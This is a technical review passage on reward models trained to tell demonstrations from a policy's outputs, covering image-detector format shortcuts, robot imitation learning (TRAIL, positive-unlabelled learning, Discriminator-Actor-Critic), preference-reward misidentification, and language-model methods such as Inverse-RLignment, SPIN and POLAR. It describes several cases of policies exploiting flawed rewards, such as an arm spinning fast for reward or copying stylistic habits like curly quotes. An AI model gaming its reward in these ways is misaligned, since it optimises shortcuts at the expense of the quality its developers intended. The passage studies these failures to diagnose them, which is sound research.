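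Newer models also find traces in HellaSwag. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B picked the right one of four endings about 70% of the time without the question and about 92% of the time with it. Some of the differences it detected were probably in quality. An AI annotator found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions. It also found language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings, though each set has three endings that could contain an error.

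With images, the trace can be unrelated to the content. GenImage is a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its natural photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail to compression, while its generated images are PNG files, which lose none. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested a detector trained on this data on uncompressed photographs of faces. It recognised 80.5% of them as natural. This rose to 94.8% when the same photographs were lightly JPEG-compressed, and to 100% when they were heavily compressed. The detector was evidently treating compression as a sign of a real photograph.

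The detectors could also use image size, because each generator produced images of one fixed size while the photographs varied. Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on images with matched compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though matching cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Before the correction, detectors were almost perfect on images from the generator they had trained on, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem.

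*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) distinguishes such format differences from content differences, which arise when the real and generated images show different things. Source classifiers for language models avoid much of the content problem because both sources answer the same prompts.

### How model text differs from human text

Human and model texts differ mainly because of how researchers collected them, the writers' stylistic habits, and the quality of the writing. Researchers usually intend the source label to represent only quality.

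Text datasets can also contain accidental differences caused by how they were collected. SWAG's generator had a 25-token limit, which cut some of its endings off unnaturally. A limit on the policy's answers could similarly leave truncated answers in reward-model data. *LLM or Human?* (2026) checked for this when comparing research abstracts and found that the model's abstracts were well below the limit, so the limit did not explain their length.

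Length is the most obvious difference, but whether people or models write more depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews averaged 155 words, while the averages for 12 language models ranged from 194 to 516. People also wrote the shortest or nearly the shortest answers in the consumer surveys of *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), and *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) found that model text was longer than human text in Hindi. In the research abstracts, however, people wrote more, averaging 189 tokens to the model's 175. A classifier could therefore learn to treat greater length as a sign of model text if trained on the reviews, but as a sign of human text if trained on the abstracts.

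Studies disagree about whether humans or models use more varied vocabulary. The human reviews had the highest share of distinct words, 0.73 compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. But the human reviews were much shorter, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that this share tends to fall as a text gets longer. Using a measure that depends less on length, *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that vocabulary was about 32% more diverse in model text than in human text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result for vocabulary, although the human texts in that work had more varied grammar.

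Studies agree more that model text is more regular than human text. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* found that words in model text were on average 6.5% less surprising given the words before them. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that model text also compresses further than human text of comparable length, a sign of recurring patterns.

Some of these patterns are grammatical. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which chat-trained models used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd, she sat down") two to five times as often as people, and turned verbs into nouns ("the completion of the task") 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier using only 66 linguistic features identified which of seven sources (six models and human writers) had produced a passage 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. *What Are LLMs Doing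 to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that clause structure and punctuation were among the most useful features for telling human and model scientific writing apart.

People also differ from one another, so a gap between two averages can be misleading. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares each model's deviation with the normal variation between consecutive passages of human text.

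Much of this research compares models with people, but many reward-model experiments take their demonstrations from a stronger model. Models also differ from one another in style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the words in models' answers with a placeholder and kept only the formatting. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each list item and add headings, while Claude used plainer lists. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed six separate clusters when mapped by style. A policy trained on another model's demonstrations could earn reward just by adopting that model's layout.

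*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that headings, bullet points and the overuse of dashes all come from one tendency to impose structure, which shows up in the prose when a model is not allowed to use formatting. This explanation is not established, but it suggests that removing one of these features can leave others that still distinguish model outputs from demonstrations.

Other differences do concern quality. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports that models often delete references when asked to improve a human text, which makes a scientific paper worse. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that because repeated phrases take up space, a person will probably express more ideas than a model within a fixed word limit. If that is right, a classifier that penalises stock phrases is partly measuring content.

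A single measurement can have any of the three causes, as these illustrations show:

| Difference | Accident of collection | Habit of style | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | a token limit cuts off one source's answers | one writer repeats the question before answering | one source answers more of the question |
| Vocabulary | the texts come from different years | one writer has favourite words | one source uses the correct technical term |
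| Formatting | copying removed one source's headings | one writer puts every key point in bold | one source numbers steps that must happen in order |
| Syntax | a limit leaves the last sentence unfinished | one writer favours participial clauses | one source makes grammatical errors |

The source label is identical in all twelve cases, so training a classifier on only the label and the text does not favor the last column over the others.

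### When style is part of the goal

Developers sometimes want the classifier to reward style. If the demonstrations are answers written for children, short sentences and plain words are much of what makes them good, so the classifier should reward those features. A longer answer may also be more complete, which is why *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of people's choices between chatbot answers in French, analyses formatting separately from length. *SCAR* (2024) reports that the style of training answers significantly affects how well a model performs after fine-tuning on them.

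No feature is superficial in itself, but the classifier tends to rely on features that are easy to learn and that distinguish demonstrations from model outputs. Whether it rewards what the developer wants therefore depends partly on luck.

A reward model can reward even a desirable feature too much. Answers for children need short sentences, but a score that keeps rising as sentences get shorter will favour fragments. A useful test of a feature is whether changing it alone would improve the answer. Shortening sentences can make an explanation easier for a child to follow, but removing the word "hates" from a story's ending does not make the ending fit the story.

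## Irrelevant features in imitation learning for robots and games

Roboticists met this problem before language-model researchers did. A robot's camera records much that has nothing to do with the task, and simulators let researchers change one object at a time and measure success directly. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed that the classifier in Ho and Ermon's adversarial method could become too accurate by learning where the blocks lay on the table. Earlier work had mostly treated such excessive accuracy as ordinary overfitting.

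### Memorised block positions

The experiments used two simulated robot arms, Jaco and Sawyer. For each task, a person steered the arm with a hand controller and recorded 100 demonstrations. The source classifier took single frames as input, without the actions, and the policy received −log(1 − D) as its reward, where D is the classifier's output. A separate score, used only for evaluation, gave one point for every step at which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

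In one task, the robot arm had to lift a red block. Plain adversarial imitation succeeded when the red block was alone but failed when the researchers added a blue and a green one. The robot and the task were the same in the demonstrations and the policy's episodes, but the classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It could then attribute any episode with a different starting arrangement to the policy.

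A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers started each training episode with a block arrangement copied from a demonstration, so the positions of the extra blocks no longer distinguished demonstrations from the agent's own episodes. The agent then performed considerably better on new arrangements.

When a classifier recognizes demonstrations by where the blocks lie at the start of an episode, a robot cannot exploit the shortcut because it does not choose those positions. All its frames get low scores, whether its grip is good or bad. A language model, by contrast, controls every token of its answer and can copy whatever the classifier rewards, including padding.

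To test the worst case, Żołna's team replaced the classifier with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every policy frame. The policy could still learn a little, because its training algorithm also replayed the demonstrations. Its final score was about half that of the team's own method when the red block was alone, and below 5 out of 200 when there were extra blocks.

The problem tends to grow as the policy improves. At first the arm moves aimlessly, so the classifier can identify demonstration frames from behaviour alone. As the policy starts to behave more like the demonstrator, behaviour becomes less useful for distinguishing the two, and the classifier has to rely on whatever irrelevant differences remain.

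### Constraining sets

General restrictions on the classifier do not solve this. The classifier needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the red one has left the table. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks.

Their own method, TRAIL, gives the classifier examples that it should be unable to tell apart. The researchers collect two "constraining sets", one from demonstrations and one from the policy's episodes, whose frames differ only in irrelevant ways. By default these are the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has not yet done anything useful. A classifier that can tell which source an opening frame came from must be using something other than behaviour. The classifier is trained to maximise

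$$G(s_E, s_A) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A)$$

where G is the usual classification objective (cross-entropy with its sign reversed), s_E and s_A are ordinary frames from the demonstrator and the policy, and the hats mark frames from the constraining sets. While the classifier is right about at least half of the constraining frames, training also pushes it to do worse on them. Below half, the second term disappears, so the classifier does not simply learn the labels in reverse.

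The researchers compared TRAIL with early stopping alone, a simpler remedy that ends the policy's episode once the classifier's score has stayed above its median for that episode for ten steps in a row. Successful frames then rarely enter the policy's data, so success still distinguishes the demonstrations. TRAIL also uses early stopping, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constraining sets. The researchers tested both methods with and without image augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, cropping and rotation of the classifier's images.

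| Method | Red block alone | Two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, with augmentation | about 165 | about 30 |
| Early stopping, without augmentation | about 115 | about 5 |
| TRAIL, with augmentation | about 155 | about 180 |
| TRAIL, without augmentation | about 165 | about 10 |

These are the best scores out of 200 in the first 12 hours of training. With augmentation, the constraint made a very large difference when there were distractors, but little difference when the red block was alone. Without augmentation, TRAIL failed with distractors, so the constraint was not enough by itself.

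TRAIL also reached the demonstrator's level at stacking and insertion tasks, while early stopping alone failed completely at insertion. When the gripper was light in one source and dark in the other, early stopping did worse than before, but TRAIL still outperformed the demonstrator. A comparison policy trained on the true score, with the same demonstrations to replay, learned only to lift, probably because the true score stays at zero until the task is done. A source classifier scores every step, so it can guide learning better than a correct but rare reward.

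The team also recorded 25 demonstrations that the classifier never trained on. With early stopping alone, the classifier's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it misclassified them as the policy's output. TRAIL's classifier gave similar scores to both sets. An ordinary held-out test exposed the fault here because memorised arrangements do not recur in new demonstrations. It would not have exposed reliance on the gripper's colour, which would be the same in both sets.

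The opening frames only show irrelevant features that are visible from the start, so the constraint does not cover differences that appear later, such as a person moving the arm more slowly or less smoothly than the policy does. The researchers also tried frames from a random policy run in both settings. These worked about as well on the hardest lifting task, but the researchers do not claim that either choice suits every problem. The approach is harder to apply to written answers, because they have no idle opening and their first words may already matter.

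### Policy outputs that already succeed

Early stopping keeps successful frames out of the policy's data. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, leave them in and change what the classifier learns from them. A source classifier treats everything the policy does as a negative example, which is reasonable at the start of training but becomes less so as the policy begins to succeed. Xu and Denil instead treat demonstrations as known successes and the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

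The difficulty is to calculate the classifier's loss on failures without knowing which outputs failed. Suppose that a share η of the policy's outputs are successes. If the classifier labels every output a failure, part of its loss comes from these successes. The demonstrations are successes too, so they show roughly how large that part is, and it can be subtracted. The classifier minimises

$$\eta\,R^1(\text{demonstrations}) + \max\big(-\beta,\; R^0(\text{policy}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{demonstrations})\big)$$

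where R¹ is the average loss when the correct label is "success" and R⁰ the average loss when it is "failure". The difference inside the brackets estimates the loss on true failures, so it should not be negative. It does become negative when a flexible network separates the two sources too well. If it falls below −β, a small tolerance, the next training step pushes it back up.

Xu and Denil used demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward rather than from humans. On a lifting task, their method performed almost as well as the demonstrator and learned faster than an ordinary source classifier with the same image augmentation. On a harder stacking task, the ordinary classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. Their method did much better, though it did not reach the best possible performance.

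The classifiers' scores on the lifting task help explain the gain. As training continued, the ordinary classifier rejected more of the held-out demonstrations. The new one continued to accept them, and it accepted a growing share of the policy's outputs as the policy improved. In another test, the objects around the target had different shapes in the demonstrations and in the policy's environment, so a classifier could tell the source of any frame from those shapes. The new method again did better than the ordinary classifier.

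A practical weakness is that η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil set it by hand and kept it fixed. A value of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. With lower values the classifier tended to label everything a failure, and with higher values it labelled everything a success.

A deeper limitation is that η determines how many outputs should pass but not which ones. Which outputs pass depends on the classifier's biases, as Xu and Denil acknowledge. A classifier of written answers could reach the required number by passing those whose formatting is most like the demonstrator's.

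Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) later compared this method with TRAIL's constraint in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They fitted the reward once on recorded episodes, then trained a policy on the same recordings. In a sliding task, the positive-unlabelled loss scored 214 and TRAIL's constraint 224, compared with 173 for a classifier that had neither. In a stacking task, the positive-unlabelled loss scored 257, but TRAIL's constraint scored 178, worse than the 232 for the classifier with neither. One possible reason is that the "demonstrations" were successful episodes drawn at random from the same recordings as the rest, so there were probably few systematic but irrelevant differences for the constraint to correct.

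### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues compared human and synthetic demonstrations directly on two simulated tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand.

With human demonstrations, classifiers worked better when they were smaller, learned more slowly and had stronger regularisation. The researchers take this as a sign that a classifier can overfit more easily to people's idiosyncrasies than to those of a trained agent. People may pause to think before they act. The demonstrators also decided when they had finished, so their recordings varied in length, while the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps. An exact match between the two may have been impossible, and the mismatch gives a classifier another way to identify the source.

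Other results are consistent with this. Hiding the actions from the classifier helped with human demonstrations, but including them was better for most tasks with synthetic demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed, so the actions differed even when the behaviour was good. A positive-unlabelled loss also did better than the other regularisers on the two human datasets.

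The mismatch may also explain why −log(1 − D) did best with human data. The divergence behind the logit reward can penalise a policy without limit for reaching situations the demonstrator never did. The divergence behind −log(1 − D) is bounded, which helps if the policy cannot avoid those situations. Orsini's team cautions that two tasks are too few for general conclusions, and some of the human hammering demonstrations may have been failures.

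Newer work also finds a large gap between training on human and synthetic demonstrations. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, with no source classifier, on a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The synthetic demonstrations were all successful and matched the human ones in number and starting positions. The average success rate was 56.7% after training on the synthetic set and 97.7% after training on the human set.

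The human and synthetic demonstrations differed in how the arm moved. When the synthetic demonstrator's speed and rotation were limited to human levels, the original model predicted its data as easily as the human data. Two sets of successful demonstrations can therefore differ in ways that are easy to detect and matter for training. Adversarial methods still use synthetic data. *SD2AIL* (2025), for example, adds demonstrations generated by a diffusion model to the expert's.

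### Rewards that depend on episode length

Even when the classifier makes no mistakes, the sign of the reward can encourage a policy to prolong an episode or cut it short.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates this with three states. The demonstrator reaches the goal in two moves, from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing, so it takes four moves.

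| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of policy's moves | Optimal D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the demonstrated route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The classifier correctly gives the backward move the lowest possible reward, but that reward is zero, so the policy loses almost nothing by going back and can then collect the reward for the first move again.

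In some tasks the same bias makes imitation look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep its balance, and the episode ends if it falls. Replacing the classifier with one that always output 0.5 gave the policy the same positive reward at every step. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning, although its reward contained no information from the demonstrations.

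The bias does harm when speed matters. People wearing virtual-reality headsets demonstrated how to move a simulated arm to a block as quickly as possible. A policy trained on 600 of these demonstrations with the always-positive reward failed completely. The logit can be positive or negative, but it has a related problem early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the policy's moves. Most of the rewards are then negative, and the policy can avoid them by ending the episode.

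The remedy is to have the classifier score the end of the episode as well. Standard methods implicitly give a finished episode a reward of zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* adds a "finished" state to both the demonstrations and the policy's episodes, and the classifier learns a reward for it that continues after the episode ends. The policy is then rewarded for finishing if the demonstrations show that it should finish. With this change, the policy quickly learned the arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

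### The same fault without source labels

Irrelevant features can also mislead a reward model that learns from preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 pairs of episodes. The episodes came from a trained policy with varying amounts of random action added. A program chose the better episode in each pair by the true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

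| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the first task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. Yet it had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm was not spinning.

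In the training episodes, joint speed correlated slightly with reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on episodes like those it had trained on. But the policy learned to spin much faster than in any training episode, which turned the small weight into a large reward. The same thing happened in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. The reward model ranked 94.3% of new pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it had an average true score of −747, compared with 179 for one trained on the true reward.

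Joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward in Reacher. When Tien and colleagues removed all such inputs, performance improved dramatically. This did not work for the feeding task, where the reward model needed the misleading input. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

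The team also tried to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data. They trained a classifier to tell that data from a policy's behaviour, froze it, and used its output as a penalty. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse. In a preliminary test, collecting new preferences on the policy's recent episodes over 50 rounds did not solve the problem either.

Source labels are therefore not the only cause, but they add to the risk because anything that identifies the demonstrator helps predict them. In Reacher the correlation with speed was slight, while in the lifting task the block positions identified the demonstrations perfectly.

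The same fault can occur without a reward model. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites work showing that policies trained directly on demonstrations can exploit irrelevant objects, and it describes the problem as unresolved even for large pretrained robot models. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a pepper-harvesting robot that succeeded in only 28.95% of attempts, which its developers blamed mainly on overfitting to irrelevant visual features. The paper proposes using knowledge of the task to divide each image into relevant and irrelevant regions, then augmenting the two differently.

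*CIVIL* (2025) explains why random changes to the training images are not enough. These changes make a policy less sensitive to colour or background, but a user may want the robot to pick up only objects of a certain colour, and varying the colours would then hide the relevant feature. In *CIVIL*'s method, people show the robot which features to use, because demonstrations alone don't make clear which ones matter.

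## Choosing which texts the reward model compares

TRAIL's constraining sets are hard to build for written answers, but language model developers can still choose which two sets of texts the classifier compares. The optimal classifier rewards only differences between the sets, so that choice limits what the reward model can learn.

### Three ways to pair the texts

Sun and van der Schaar built their 2024 method, Inverse-RLignment, around this choice. After supervised fine-tuning, the developer has both the initial policy and the fine-tuned one. The demonstrations and the outputs of the two policies make three sets of answers, which can be paired in three ways.

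The obvious pairing uses demonstrations as positive examples and the initial policy's answers as negative ones. Sun and van der Schaar warn that this may teach shortcuts. They expect pairing demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's answers to be worse, because fine-tuning has already closed part of the gap in quality and the writers' habits make up more of the remaining difference. They recommend leaving the demonstrations out of the comparison and training the classifier to tell the fine-tuned policy's answers from the initial policy's. The same model wrote both sets, and the demonstrations affect the reward only through what the policy learned from them.

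The experiments used two sets of prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing each dialogue. Its content filter left only 25,600 demonstrations for the 42,500 harmlessness prompts. The policy was GPT-2 for harmlessness and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for helpfulness, both far weaker than GPT-4.

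Each reward model picked best-of-N answers from the fine-tuned policy, and publicly available reward models then scored the selections. The recommended pairing gave the highest win rates and scores of the three, and it matched or beat a reward model trained on preference labels.

GPT-4 also compared the selected answers with those of the fine-tuned policy alone. It judged each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times.

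| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained reward against fine-tuned policy alone | 67.7% / 14.7% / 17.6% | 93.2% / 3.9% / 2.9% |
| Preference-trained reward against fine-tuned policy alone | 48.6% / 26.0% / 25.4% | 94.3% / 3.6% / 2.1% |
| Source-trained reward against preference-trained reward | 42.2% / 35.1% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 29.8% / 38.3% |

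GPT-4 judged the answers clearly better when the source-trained reward selected them, and that reward was trained without human preference labels. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. It judged only the recommended pairing, so the ranking of the three pairings depends entirely on the public reward models.

The researchers also capped answers at the average length of the demonstrations, which was 48 tokens for harmlessness and 128 for helpfulness. This makes the comparison fairer, but a reward model's preference for longer answers would be hard to detect.

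### What fine-tuning copies

The study measured how good the selected answers were, not which features the reward models used. Its explanation is also incomplete. Supervised fine-tuning copies style as well as substance, so a policy fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers picks up some of GPT-4's style, which distinguishes it from the initial policy.

In the quotation-mark example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the policy's share of right answers from 60% to 65% and its share of answers with curly marks from 5% to 90%, while the demonstrator's shares stay at 80% and 95%. Suppose also that the demonstrator has another habit that the weaker policy cannot imitate, which appears in 95% of the demonstrator's answers but only 5% of the policy's, both before and after fine-tuning. The optimal classifier for each pairing would then add the following amounts to an answer's logit.

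| Change to the answer | Initial policy against demonstrations | Fine-tuned policy against demonstrations | Initial against fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Use curly marks, which fine-tuning copied | 5.89 | 0.75 | 5.14 |
| Add the habit that fine-tuning did not copy | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0 |

The pairing that Sun and van der Schaar recommend removes the reward for the habit that the policy cannot imitate. That may matter a lot when GPT-2 is learning from GPT-4, since a classifier could separate their texts by general fluency and learn little else. But with this pairing, curly quotation marks earn 24 times as much reward as a correct answer, up from six times. The pairing therefore helps if fine-tuning cannot copy most of the irrelevant differences, and makes matters worse if style is easier to copy than quality.

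The recommended pairing may also have worked better because the reward models had to rank answers from the fine-tuned policy, and only this pairing used such answers as positive examples. A classifier that compares demonstrations with the initial policy's outputs is not trained on the kind of text it will later score, while one that compares demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's outputs learns to reject that kind of text.

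Best-of-N results also understate the harm. If nine in ten candidates have curly marks, a large reward for curly marks seldom changes which one is selected, so good results do not establish that the reward is safe to train against.

### The policy as its own classifier

For the recommended pairing, the optimal score is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the fine-tuned policy to its probability under the initial one. The developer has both models and can compute this ratio directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of ratio to avoid training a separate reward model.

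DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective described earlier. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises it is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

where C(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where C(x) cancels, and adjusts the policy itself until the chosen answers outscore the rejected ones. If the chosen answer is a demonstration and the rejected one is the policy's own, the policy doubles as a source classifier. The only way it can register that curly marks are typical of demonstrations is to make curly marks more probable in its own writing. A shortcut therefore changes the policy's behaviour at once, without a separate round of reinforcement learning.

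Sun and van der Schaar tried this with GPT-4's demonstrations as the chosen answers and the initial policy's as the rejected ones. In both tasks it worked better than DPO on the original preference data, according to the public reward models. But the chosen answers changed along with the labels, so the result doesn't show that source labels are better than preference labels. GPT-4's answers may have been better examples, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones.

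Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned the idea into a repeated procedure known as SPIN. It begins with a policy that has already been through supervised fine-tuning:

1. The current policy answers the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset.
2. Training adjusts a copy of the policy to minimise

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

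where y is the demonstration, y′ the policy's own answer, π_t the policy from the previous round and λ a constant.

3. The new policy replaces the old one and writes the next round of negative examples.

This is DPO's loss, with λ in place of β and last round's policy as the reference. Chen and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches its minimum, the new policy satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

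With λ = 1, the policy would match the demonstrations after one round. With λ = 2, it would close half of the gap in log-odds. With λ = ½, it would overshoot: a policy that started with curly marks in 5% of its answers would pass the demonstrator's 95% and reach more than 99.9%. Fresh negative examples would then bring the rate back down, because the policy would be using curly marks more often than the demonstrator.

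Chen and colleagues also show that once the policy matches the demonstrations, further training is not worthwhile for any λ. SPIN therefore trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's habits, good and bad, but not to exaggerate them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this target also limits how well the policy can perform.

The SPIN paper describes the demonstrations as human, but the conversations came from UltraChat, which OpenAI's Turbo models generated. The policy was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the same data. Over four rounds with 50,000 prompts, its average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. After one round, SPIN matched DPO trained on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, and after two rounds it scored higher.

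These gains are hard to explain as imitation of style, since most of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. But such tests also wouldn't show whether the policy had started padding its answers. One of the paper's examples is consistent with both real improvement and imitation of style. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the initial policy made up exact percentages. After one round, it began by saying that it had no access to current data, as the demonstration did, and then described the options in general terms. The new answer is more honest, but it also repeats a stock phrase of OpenAI's models.

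SPIN pairs demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's answers, the pairing Sun and van der Schaar consider most prone to shortcuts. In their harmlessness test, the fine-tuned policy scored 1.785 on the public reward model, and SPIN scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769 over three rounds. Their method scored 2.171 with best-of-10 and 2.333 with best-of-50. This comparison favours their method because it kept the best of many answers. SPIN's failure to improve on the fine-tuned policy is more informative, though it comes from one task and a small policy.

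### Learning a reward from fine-tuning data

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrive at a similar procedure from a different starting point. They look for the reward whose optimal policy, under a KL penalty, would make the demonstrations most likely. They prove that they can do this by alternating updates of the reward model and the policy, much as in GAIL, without a full round of policy training for every candidate reward.

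They developed one version with a separate reward model and another that defines the reward through the policy, as DPO does. SPIN is the special case of the second version in which the policy generates all its negative examples at the start of each round. In theory, the first version alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. Alternating took a lot of compute, so in practice they fitted the reward model once on the whole dataset and then trained the policy against it.

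The experiment with the separate reward model used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and 10,000 answers from HH-RLHF as demonstrations. Language models had written these answers, and human raters had preferred them to alternatives. The trained policy scored higher than supervised fine-tuning did, but this is weak evidence because the reward model that graded the results was also used to select the 10,000 training answers.

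They also ran a more informative test on new pairs of answers, after training the policies without any rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, while both reward-learning methods favoured the preferred answer. Raters had chosen between two answers from similar models, so recognising the policy's own style would not have been enough to pick the right one. This suggests that contrasting demonstrations with the policy's answers can teach something about quality. However, a difference in length could explain part of the result, because each added token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

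Refreshing the negative examples more often made little difference. Two rounds of SPIN raised the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's benchmark score from 59.48 to 61.02. With the same total amount of training, the model reached 61.03 with ten refreshes instead of two, and 60.25 with sixteen.

### Many policies and a reference answer

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of source recognition. They treat telling policies apart as a general skill that a reward model should learn before it sees any human judgements. Unlike an ordinary source classifier, their method, POLAR, compares many policies and judges each answer against a reference.

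To build the training data, they cut a random opening of up to 1,024 tokens from ordinary text and drew two policies from a pool. One policy continued the text twice, and the other continued it once. The pool held 106 open models and 78 intermediate versions of another, and it produced 3.6 trillion tokens in total. The reward model takes the prompt, a reference and a candidate, and learns to give a higher score when the same policy wrote both texts:

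$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b_1)\big)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two continuations by one policy, and b₁ is the continuation by the other.

A shorter stage then trains the reward model on human preferences. Annotators ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During later policy training, the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

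In tests of agreement with human rankings, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR scored 81.0% on science and technical questions, while earlier reward models scored at most 54.8%. When used as the reward for reinforcement learning, POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.36 to 56.33. The best competing reward model, which is about ten times larger, raised the average to 49.64.

POLAR has an advantage because it is given a strong model's answer when it scores. Dou and colleagues separated this effect from others by training the same policy, InternLM3-8B, with weaker versions of the reward model.

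| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.49 |
| Human rankings only | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 60.76 |
| Human rankings, reference answers and policy pre-training | 63.18 |

Pre-training on policy recognition therefore contributed more than a third of the gain. The references alone cannot explain the result either, because the same policy scored 56.44 after supervised fine-tuning on them.

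Using a variety of policies prevents one kind of shortcut. Any policy in the pool can supply the matching text for one prompt and the mismatched text for another, so a rule such as "longer is better" does not predict the label. If the reference is short, a policy cannot raise its score indefinitely by padding its output.

But the pre-training task rewards any resemblance to the reference, including in length, layout or recurring phrases. Policies have distinctive habits, and the task requires the reward model to recognise them. Dou and colleagues even preserved some of these habits on purpose. When a policy fell into a repetitive loop, they shortened the repeated passage but left enough to show the tendency. The shortcut has changed from a fixed preference to a preference for whatever style the reference has.

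The scores after pre-training alone support this reading. The 1.8-billion-parameter version agreed with human rankings 66.3% of the time, while a general-purpose OpenAI model that only measured how similar the candidate's text was to the reference scored 65.5%. The reward model's agreement rose to 74.0% after training on human rankings. It seems to gain useful knowledge from recognising policies, but it does not learn from that alone which differences matter.

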